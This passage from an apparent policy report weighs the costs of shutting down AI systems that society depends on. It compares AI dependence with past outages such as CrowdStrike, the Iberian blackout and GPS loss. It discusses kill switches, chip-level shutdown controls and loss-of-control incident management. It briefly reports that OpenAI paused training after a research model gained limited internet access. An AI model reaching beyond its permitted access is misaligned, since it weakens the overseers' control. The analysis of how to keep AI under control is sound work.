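| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Others on the same supply may lose power |

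The bill would be most useful for shutting down the model, because it would let officials compel the developer directly. It would give them little power over a utility or an internet carrier, which would not normally be a covered company.

The bill's shutdown power might not reach every copy of a model. Colgan and colleagues describe a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it and runs it on rented computers. The original developer has no operational control over the adapted version, and the firm might earn too little for the bill to cover it. The firm's customers could still depend on the system as heavily as a large supplier's customers do.

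### What companies can already stop

Companies can stop much of their AI without any new law. The RAND researcher Michael Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" if a company controls the servers that run a model, and may only require unplugging a cable. He thinks a worldwide stop would be almost impossible, but that local measures would have been enough for the incidents so far.

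Some commercial tools are more selective. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one AI agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). It blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its job. A bank could use such a tool to stop one faulty agent while the others kept working.

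Other proposals would build the stop into the hardware. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if none arrived. This would make a general shutdown much easier to enforce, but anything that interrupted the messages, such as a cyberattack or a solar storm, could also switch off every service running on those chips. Even if the messages got through 99.99 percent of the time, chips would go without them for about 53 minutes a year, which could be disastrous for a system that balances a power grid.

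Vermeer thinks companies have incentives not to shut down an AI system even when doing so is easy, because they bear the competitive and operational costs. This is a reason to let someone outside the company order a shutdown, but the outsider may not choose better. A minister who fears blame for inaction, for example, might order one too readily.

OpenAI stopped some of its own work in 2026. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

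These pauses show that a leading company can interrupt its research, but withdrawing a service is much harder. Customers don't depend on a model that is still in training, so a pause mainly affects the developer, which loses time and leaves computers idle. A training pause also gives no protection against a dangerous model that customers already use. Half of US adults think AI development should pause, according to a poll that Frazier cites, but such a pause could leave every existing service running.

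A 35-second halt is plainly good for a training job that has gone wrong, but it would leave a payments network almost no time to switch to a backup. For the network, the hours or weeks needed to recover would matter more than the speed of the halt.

### Costly or impossible

Ross Gruetzemacher's distinction in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* helps explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. He adopts a definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible. Extremely costly cases need a response plan, while impossible cases need preventive work, such as physical shutdown controls that software can't override, so that regaining control becomes costly rather than impossible.

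The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act are mainly trying to keep it possible to shut AI systems down. Bambauer and Nguyen's story begins after software controls have failed, and their warning about infrastructure is about the harm a successful shutdown would cause. A law could keep shutdown possible without reducing that harm.

Gruetzemacher's examples of accidental loss of control include a society that has relied on AI for so long that it can't collectively decide to switch the AI off. He calls the gradual version "slow capture." A mandatory off switch would not prevent this, because the obstacle is the harm that using the switch would cause.

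Gruetzemacher also proposes a rule for when to accept that harm. No one should use an emergency measure unless the damage from the incident is of roughly the same order as the damage from the measure. He sorts these measures into three increasingly broad classes: stops confined to a single data centre, restrictions on critical infrastructure, and a widespread shutdown of infrastructure such as power.

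This is sensible, but the classes can mislead when a society depends heavily on an AI system. Shutting down one data centre is in the mildest class, yet if the model there ran a country's payments, stopping it could do more damage than restricting a whole region's internet. Gruetzemacher considers how deeply AI is embedded when he classifies incidents. Officials would need to know the same about the AI each switch would turn off before an emergency happens.

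He argues that preparing society for the side effects of a shutdown would make leaders more willing to order one. Backup food and power supplies would reduce the harm, so a smaller threat would justify acting. In the earlier example of a 1,000-unit disaster, backups that cut the shutdown's harm from 100 units to 30 would lower the threshold for acting from a 10 percent chance of disaster to 3 percent. A law that required the switch but not the backups would leave the threshold at 10 percent.

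## How much society depends on AI now

The harm from a shutdown today would depend on how heavily essential services rely on AI. Most of the available figures measure use, which can be a poor guide to reliance. Almost every office worker uses a spellchecker but could manage without it, while a whole country relies on the software that balances its power grid, even though only a few dozen people may ever use it.

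### What the usage figures measure

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) put the share between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026, and TechInformed put it at just over 21 percent for the second quarter. Older figures aren't comparable because in November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

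Most of these firms use AI narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of the same survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that 57 percent of those used it in three or fewer functions. That leaves only about 8 percent of all firms (43 percent of the 18 percent) using it in four or more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI. According to National Academies slides on the survey, 71 percent of firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

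AI use is more common among workers than among firms, but most workers who use it do so less than daily. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).

None of these figures measures what would happen if the AI stopped. To measure that, researchers would have to ask each firm Kaminov's question of how long it could continue safely without AI.

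AI laboratories are among the heaviest users. Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October. Each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The share is much lower elsewhere. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 4 percent of the code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in early 2026.

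Anthropic built capable models in 2024 with far less code, so the 90 percent figure may overstate its dependence. The figures don't show how much of the new code Anthropic needs, or how much of it the engineers could maintain by hand. The second question is more worrying, because engineers may not fully understand code that they have only directed and reviewed.

People use AI partly for work that nobody did before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers in which 45 percent described doing familiar work faster and 36.9 percent described doing work that had been beyond their reach. Without AI, developers would do the familiar work more slowly and might have to abandon the new work.

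### What happens when people go without it

A better test of dependence is to take the AI away. Italy's data protection authority did this in 2023, when it temporarily forced ChatGPT offline in the country. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites research that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output over a short period, and an improvement among less experienced developers. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few people had reorganised their work around it.

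Frequent chatbot users now find it much harder to stop using them. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten people in South Korea who relied heavily on chatbots to go without them for four working days. The participants postponed some tasks, abandoned others and settled for rougher writing. One student said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. However, some participants got better help from other people than they had from the chatbot.

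People can cope with losing AI by postponing work, but only until their deadlines. Ten volunteers knew they would get their chatbots back on the fifth day, so their experience can't show what a month without them would be like.

Some software developers now refuse to work without AI, even when paid. METR pays experienced developers to do their own tasks and randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one. In an experiment that began in August 2025, more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

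The measured gains do not easily explain this reluctance. METR's previous experiment, in early 2025, found that AI made developers 19 percent slower. In the newer one, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new ones, but both margins of error included zero. The true time saving was probably larger, because developers tended not to submit the tasks on which AI helped most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

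Someone who strongly prefers a tool may still be able to work without it. The software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) mostly linked their dependence to getting through routine work faster.

### Whether skills decay

People who prefer to work with AI could become unable to work without it if their skills decayed. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-spotting AI in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI for some examinations and not for others, depending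 on the date.

The study compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the endoscopists started using AI to 648 from the three months after, also done without AI. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a drop of about a fifth.

These doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so losing that much skill in three months would be alarming. But they also became busier over the same period and may have hurried. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The study has no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look most carefully for adenomas.

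Zhou (2025) criticised this omission in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. She also found it unclear how patients had ended up in the unassisted group, and doubted that statistical adjustment had removed every relevant difference between the earlier and later patients.

With the AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the earlier level, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Lost skill could explain both declines if the AI only partly made up for it, but so could different patients or a heavier workload. Without the AI, endoscopists found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at the same rate as before, about 0.06 per examination.

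A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in how often endoscopists detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
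| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after it lost the AI. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore fade once the AI is gone. If they are right, a hospital that lost its AI for good would recover fairly quickly.

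The trial isn't precise enough to rule out a drop among experienced doctors nearly as large as the Polish one. Its margin of error allows their odds of finding a polyp to have fallen by as much as 24 percent, which would take the rate from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

Fear of deskilling is widespread, but direct evidence of it is scarce. In a survey reported by Scientific American, 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes longer-term colonoscopy data as reassuring, although Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve over three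 years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

Research on programming has mostly examined whether people learn new skills, which affects how many experts will be available later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

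Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns in how developers used the assistant, and average quiz scores differed widely among them. Developers who let the AI write or debug most of their code averaged between 24 and 39 percent, depending on the pattern, while those who asked it to explain things averaged between 65 and 86 percent. These subgroups were small, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

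Results in education are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which a basic AI tutor raised scores on practice maths problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17 percent. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, studied 211 undergraduates and found that those who could use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate unaided test and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gain faded for those who had the AI write their essays.

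The effect of AI assistance on people's unaided work varies, even among professionals. Contractor and Reyes cite research in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. This may only be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help.

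The most likely reading of these studies is that people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when they hand a whole task to AI, and that this happens much less when they use AI to check or explain. None of the studies followed people who had delegated their work for years, which is the situation Park and colleagues' pessimistic model describes.

### Outages and withdrawals so far

Interruptions have been frequent but short. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, a page that tracks users' complaints, lists 17 Claude incidents in the 12 months to 24 August 2026. They lasted 49 minutes on average and about 14 hours in total, or 0.16 percent of the year. Ookla's count is much higher, at 39 days of serious disruption in early 2026 alone, probably because it includes every affected day, however brief the problem.

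In a typical outage on 29 September 2026, Claude's chat service, its coding tool and the API that connects it to other companies' software all began returning errors at 14:00 UTC. Most services had recovered by 14:59, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026). Outages can also start outside the AI company. In November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide, as Oh and colleagues note. Losing a chatbot for an hour is a nuisance for most users, and it doesn't exhaust any buffer that lasts longer than an hour.

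People can also come to rely on an AI model emotionally. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who thought of GPT-4o as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The removal put few essential tasks at risk because users immediately had a newer model that could do the same work. The pressure to restore GPT-4o came largely from the emotional attachment that Hendrycks and colleagues had expected.

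The US military's removal of Claude is more informative, because the military meant it to last. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

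The 180 days are a rough guide to how hard the department expected it would be to replace Claude. If staff could have switched to another model in an afternoon, the department would have had little reason to allow six months for removing something it considered a security risk. But the figure probably overstates the technical difficulty, because large government bodies are slow to replace even trivial software.

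Two courts then ruled on separate parts of the dispute. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order blocked the wider campaign, which had told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and had told military contractors to stop even unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

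On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude under a different procurement rule. The decision let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This suggests that the removal was unfinished three weeks after the original deadline of 2 September, although the lawsuits may explain some of the delay. There is no public sign that any military service failed as a result, but the Pentagon would have good reason to keep such a failure secret.

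By contrast, the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two newer models allowed only 90 minutes. Whether or not anyone planned it, the two timetables fit the logic of termination shock, because they allowed a phase-out for the system that staff already used but not for the models that hardly anyone had adopted.

| Interruption | Did essential services depend on it? | Was it sudden? | Did it last? |
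|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Hardly | Yes | A few days |
| Department of War's removal of Claude, from March 2026 | Possibly | No, up to 180 days allowed | Yes |
| Two Claude models, June 2026 | Hardly | Yes | Up to 19 days |
| Claude outage, 29 September 2026 | Possibly | Yes | About an hour |

### Power, hospitals, finance and defence

All four of these sectors have depended on automation for decades, which makes it easy to overstate their dependence on recent AI. Grid operators, for instance, use software to adjust power stations every few seconds, which no team of people could do by hand. But this is conventional engineering software, so an order to switch off language models wouldn't affect it. Operators also use machine learning to forecast demand and wind, but they could fall back on cruder forecasts and keep more power in reserve. If a general-purpose model took over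 second-by-second control, the grid would immediately depend on it heavily, but no operator is publicly known to have handed over that control.

Hospitals would struggle without their electronic records and monitoring equipment, but most of their recent AI gives advice or saves time. In colonoscopy, the doctor still holds the instrument and watches the screen. Even if lost skill caused the whole decline seen in Poland, doctors would miss adenomas in about six more patients per hundred. Some of those patients might later develop cancer, which is a serious harm, but the endoscopy service would keep running. A hospital that had let its radiologists go because AI read the scans would be much worse off if it lost that AI.

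Finance probably comes closer to depending heavily on AI. Banks were using machine learning to detect fraud long before chatbots existed, and a bank that has scrapped its older screening software, like the one in Shelby's example, can't process payments safely without its model. Whether this could cause a shock across society depends on how many such banks rely on the same supplier, and there seems to be no public count.

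The clearest example of a lasting withdrawal of general-purpose AI is in defence, where there was an order to remove Claude. The withdrawal was gradual and rival models were available, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened if Claude had disappeared overnight. Missile defences and modern aircraft also depend on automation that works faster than people can, but the order didn't cover those systems.

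No AI system is publicly known to meet all three conditions for a shock to society today. General-purpose models can stop suddenly, and a government could make the stop last, but as far as outsiders can tell, essential services could still use staff, older software or another model instead. But a start-up that has built its only product on one model could already go bankrupt if it lost that model for a month.

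A wider shock is most likely in software development, and it would happen only if all the leading models stopped at once. Developers who lost only Claude could switch to a rival, many of them within a day. If every leading model stopped for several months, companies would have to maintain a growing amount of AI-written code by hand, including software that banks, hospitals and power companies use. Urgent security repairs might be the first essential work to fall behind. Anthropic's own engineers would have extra difficulty, because they would lose the tool that writes over 90 percent of their code.

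## What happens when infrastructure stops suddenly

The best evidence about sudden stops comes from older technology, because no AI system is publicly known to meet all three conditions for a shock. In July 2024 a faulty file crashed millions of computers, and in April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost electricity within about 90 seconds. Satellite navigation has never failed everywhere for long, but a study for the US government estimated the cost of a month without it.

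### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors a computer for signs of attack. On Windows machines, part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system and loads early so it can detect malicious software that also starts early. A bug in that part can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike also sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to one of these files. In February 2024 the company had introduced a new type of description with 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every automated test, and the first few files sent to customers, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so Falcon never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a file that specified what to match in that field.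 Falcon tried to read the missing value, read past the end of its list into the wrong part of the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

Computers had practically no buffer, because each one crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of a certain kind of communication between programs. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the fault hit millions of Windows devices. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* lists airlines, banks and healthcare services among the victims. Many of them had little in common except their security supplier.

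Nothing took over automatically. A spare computer didn't help if it also ran Windows and Falcon and had received the same file. Staff had to manage with whatever machines still worked, such as those with a different operating system or security software.

Repair was slow because many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download a corrected file. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the bad file by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online. That number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the machines had essentially recovered. The figure doesn't cover cancelled flights or postponed appointments, and there is no agreed estimate of the total cost.

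The harm came from Falcon disabling the computers it ran on, not from the loss of its protection, which most customers could have done without for a few hours at modest risk. The outage is therefore good evidence of how quickly a shared fault can spread and how long repairs by hand take, but it provides little evidence of how much anyone depended on Falcon itself.

### The Iberian blackout

Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits. Power stations help by absorbing or supplying reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering any net energy. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. On 28 April 2025 Spain's grid couldn't absorb enough of it, and the voltage rose until power stations began disconnecting to protect themselves.

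A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to several weaknesses acting together. In the half hour before the collapse, power flows on the grid twice began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, so when their output dropped, they absorbed less and the voltage rose further.

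During the Iberian blackout, a transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Plants near Badajoz disconnected 19 seconds later, removing another 727 megawatts, and plants in several other provinces followed almost immediately, removing 928 more. Each loss raised the voltage and triggered the next. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first disconnection, the last link to France had stopped carrying power and the Spanish and Portuguese grids had collapsed. Nearly 60 million people live in the two countries, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

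Both countries had an automatic defence that disconnects some customers when generation falls short. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's findings, notes that this defence worked as designed. But it was built for shortages of power and couldn't stop a collapse that began with excessive voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power. Operators had to connect them by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected.

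One automatic safeguard did work, disconnecting the lines to France quickly enough to keep the collapse from spreading to the rest of Europe (heise, *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*).

Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators can't simply switch a dead grid back on. They can bring in power from a neighbouring grid or use a "black start", in which a plant that can start without outside power energises the lines around it and gradually reconnects customers. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts later, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists the first French line as live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse.

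By 15:30, Spain had eight separate areas running from black starts, according to Power Peak Digest. But attempts failed in at least six others, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those from neighbouring zones.

Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, which was also down, so it had to restart alone. It relied on two black-start plants, one hydroelectric and one gas-fired. The first had part of the grid running at 16:11, more than three and a half hours into the blackout, and the second did at 17:26, according to SEP, an association of Polish electrical engineers. A line from Spain began supplying power at 18:36. Portugal's transmission grid was fully working again by 00:22 the next day, and Spain's by about 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that it had restored 99.95 percent of demand by 07:00.

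The panel attributed the delays to phone failures at power stations and local network companies, black-start units that were hard to start, and solar panels that made the restored areas unstable because operators could neither monitor nor control them. It recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, and communications that can work for 24 hours without public networks. A black-start plant that won't start in a blackout is an example of what Shelby calls a fictional fallback, even though its special equipment is there for emergency restarts.

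The blackout has no agreed cost either, but its size allows a rough estimate. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to Digital Substation. If power returned at a steady rate over 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, the missing electricity was

(25,638 × 16 + 5,900 × 12) ÷ 2 ≈ 240,000 megawatt-hours.

At the $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour used in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, the damage would be $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion.

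### A month without satellite navigation

GPS satellites broadcast a precise time signal. A receiver works out its position by comparing signals from at least four satellites. Phone networks, electricity companies and financial markets use the time itself. Of the 16 industries the US government classes as critical infrastructure, 14 have widely adopted GPS.

NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, published a study of a hypothetical 30-day GPS failure (NIST, 2020). The researchers estimated that it would cost about $1 billion a day, or up to 50 percent more if it overlapped with several weeks of the spring planting season, for a total of roughly $30 billion to $45 billion.

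This estimate is a careful guess, based on interviews with nearly 200 experts, about something that has never happened. The researchers didn't know whether any attack or solar storm could cause such a long outage. They also assumed that the European, Russian and Chinese satellite systems would fail at the same time. Parker and Irvine cite those systems as evidence that societies protect what they depend on, and many receivers could switch to them if only GPS failed. In other respects the estimate is probably too low, because it covers only ten sectors.

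How long a service keeps working after GPS stops depends on what it uses GPS for. Anyone who relies on it for precise positioning would notice at once, but phone networks use it only to keep their own clocks accurate. Without GPS, the cheapest of these clocks keep good enough time for a few hours and the best for more than a month. Fixed-line networks mostly have good clocks, so the outage would barely affect them. Most mobile networks would work normally for 24 to 48 hours, after which calls would drop as people moved between masts, and data would slow down.

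The estimated losses in telecommunications show how much those first two days are worth.

| Day of the outage | Average estimated loss that day |
|---|---|
| 1 | $37 million |
| 2 | $61 million |
| 4 | $222 million |
| 15 | $357 million |
| 30 | $431 million |

The first two days account for only 1 percent of the 30-day total of $9.8 billion. These figures average the opinions of just seven experts, who disagreed about what would happen later. One expected mobile networks to fail completely after about two weeks, while several thought some service would survive the month.

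Farming could lose even more. Farmers use GPS to steer machinery and plant quickly, and many crops have a planting window of only about 15 days. Many modern planters are too large for a driver to follow the rows by eye and lack the markers that older machines used. Many operators also haven't recently planted without GPS. Experts' estimates of the revenue farmers would lose from the affected crops in a spring outage averaged 17 percent and ranged from 5 to 50 percent. The average implies a loss of $15.5 billion, which farmers couldn't make up later in the year.

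The researchers judged that GPS had brought shipping negligible benefits, because sailors already had adequate ways to navigate. But losing GPS would now do significant harm, partly because the United States switched off Loran, an older navigation system that used radio transmitters on the ground. Replacing a working system with a slightly more convenient one can therefore create serious dependence for very little gain. The same could happen to a company that replaces reliable software with an AI system that does the same job.

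A backup looks clearly worth building. RTI International, the research institute that carried out the NIST study, considers the loss of $1 billion a day far greater than the cost of a backup. In Britain, a satellite outage could cost more than £1.4 billion in 24 hours, according to NPL, the national measurement laboratory. That is more than the American figure, even though Britain's economy is much smaller, so the two estimates must cover different things.

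The UK government has started to pay for backups. It announced a £155 million package, including £71 million to begin building eLoran, a modern version of Loran, and £68 million for a national network of atomic clocks. The package is worth about a ninth of what NPL estimates a one-day outage would cost. RNTF's *UK Invests £180 Million in National Timing Centre to Back Up GNSS* (2026) reported that the government launched a £180 million programme for the clocks in March 2026. RNTF, a group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, describes the British plan as a combination of satellites, ground-based radio and time signals sent over optical fibre. An attack on one would be unlikely to disable the others.

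This is good design, but it is late. According to GovConExec, Britain plans to have eLoran partly working by 2028 and fully working by 2030, 35 years after GPS became fully operational. Canada's version was still a proposal in November 2026, according to RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026). The same month, RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026) reported that the US Space Force had hired the satellite company OneWeb to provide positioning and timing. OneWeb's satellites could help if GPS failed by itself, but a severe solar storm might damage both.

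### Buffers, substitutes and shared weaknesses

| | CrowdStrike | Iberian blackout | GPS (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before harm | Almost none | Seconds | None for precise positioning, one to two days for most mobile networks |
| What took over | Unaffected computers and manual work | Power from neighbours and black-start plants | Local clocks and older methods, where they survive |
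| Time to recover | About 10 days | 12 to 16 hours for the transmission grids | Unknown |
| Cost | No agreed figure | Very roughly $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion | About $30 billion to $45 billion over 30 days |
| How the failure spreads | The same faulty file reaches every machine | Each disconnection causes the next | Many industries lose the same signal |

A system with a short buffer can still recover quickly. The Iberian grid collapsed in seconds but was working again within a day, because restoring one transmission line can bring back a whole district. Recovery was slower for CrowdStrike's customers, who had to repair many of their computers one at a time. At 15 minutes per repair, 20 technicians would need 125 hours to fix 10,000 machines, or more than five days without a break.

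After an accident, an AI supplier could probably restart its model for everyone at once, much as a grid operator can restore a district. If the model never came back, each customer would have to connect and test its own replacement. This would be more like the CrowdStrike repair, and it would take longest where there were few engineers.

Substitutes worked when they didn't share the fault that caused the outage. France could send power to Spain because the lines between them had disconnected before the collapse could spread. Spare computers running Falcon were useless because they had the same fault as the computers they were meant to replace. A second AI supplier would likewise help only if it didn't share the first supplier's fault.

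Organisations that rely on GPS can also lengthen their buffer against an outage. A phone company that installs better clocks can run for days or weeks longer without the signal. The nearest equivalent for AI is work prepared in advance, such as several days of delivery routes.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that a fallback has to work in a real emergency. Spain had black-start plants, which are meant to start without power from the grid, but some failed when the whole grid was dead and the phones weren't working. Similarly, having staff work without AI for an afternoon while every other system keeps running would be a weak test of whether they could cope in an emergency.

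A fallback also has to suit the kind of failure. The Iberian grid's defences could handle a shortage of power but not a surge in voltage. Similarly, software that switches AI suppliers during an outage may not switch if the AI stays online but gives bad answers.

An error like CrowdStrike's could happen with AI in much the same way, since a supplier can update a model for all its customers at once. CrowdStrike now sends its files to a small group first and then to larger and larger ones, and it gives customers more control over when they receive them. AI suppliers could release updates the same way. This works best for faults that show up quickly, like a crash. It would help less with a model that behaved well for months before doing something dangerous.

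The recoveries are a much poorer guide to a deliberate shutdown, because everyone involved wanted the service back. Operators in Spain, Portugal, France and Morocco were all trying to restore power, and French electricity was a perfect substitute for Spanish electricity. If a dangerous AI system were shut down, some people would try to restart it while others tried to keep it off, and the substitutes might be dangerous too.

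After the Iberian blackout, operators restored power within a day, but the final report on the cause took nearly 11 months. Restarting the grid before anyone fully understood the failure was reasonable because electricity wasn't dangerous in itself and another blackout was a tolerable risk. With a dangerous AI system, people would want to understand the problem before turning it back on. If that took 11 months, very few services could wait, so those that depended on the system would have to rely almost entirely on replacements.

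None of the real outages lasted that long, so although they are good evidence about sudden stops, they tell us little about lasting ones. The GPS study does cover a month, but it relied on experts imagining the outage.

Unlike an accident, a deliberate stop can be scheduled. A government that had to switch off GPS for a month could wait until farmers had finished planting, which might avoid up to $15 billion in losses by the NIST study's estimate. It could also wait for a less disruptive time to switch off an AI system, if the danger were not too urgent.

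## What happens when entrenched systems are withdrawn by plan

A month-long stop does less harm if its date is well chosen. Withdrawing a system permanently is harder, because people need a replacement. Between 2014 and 2024 the financial industry replaced LIBOR, an interest rate written into hundreds of trillions of dollars of contracts. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, 21 years after a law first set out how to close them. Sri Lanka banned imports of chemical fertiliser in 2021 and reversed the ban after about seven months.

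### Replacing LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow without collateral. A panel of banks submitted figures, and an administrator published an average. Other lenders used that average to set the interest on their own loans. A company might owe interest at LIBOR plus 2 percentage points, so its payments rose and fell with LIBOR.

The Federal Reserve convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC) in November 2014 to find a replacement for dollar LIBOR. In its closing report, ARRC (2023) estimated that dollar LIBOR was used in about $200 trillion of contracts, ten times the yearly output of the United States. The total for all currencies was about $350 trillion, according to *From LIBOR to risk-free rates*, a post by the LMA, a loan industry association.

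After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators found that some banks had tried to manipulate LIBOR. Banks had also largely stopped the kind of borrowing from one another that LIBOR was meant to measure, so most submissions relied on judgement instead of transactions. Some banks wanted to leave the panel, which could have ended LIBOR without anyone planning it, and British regulators spent years persuading them to stay.

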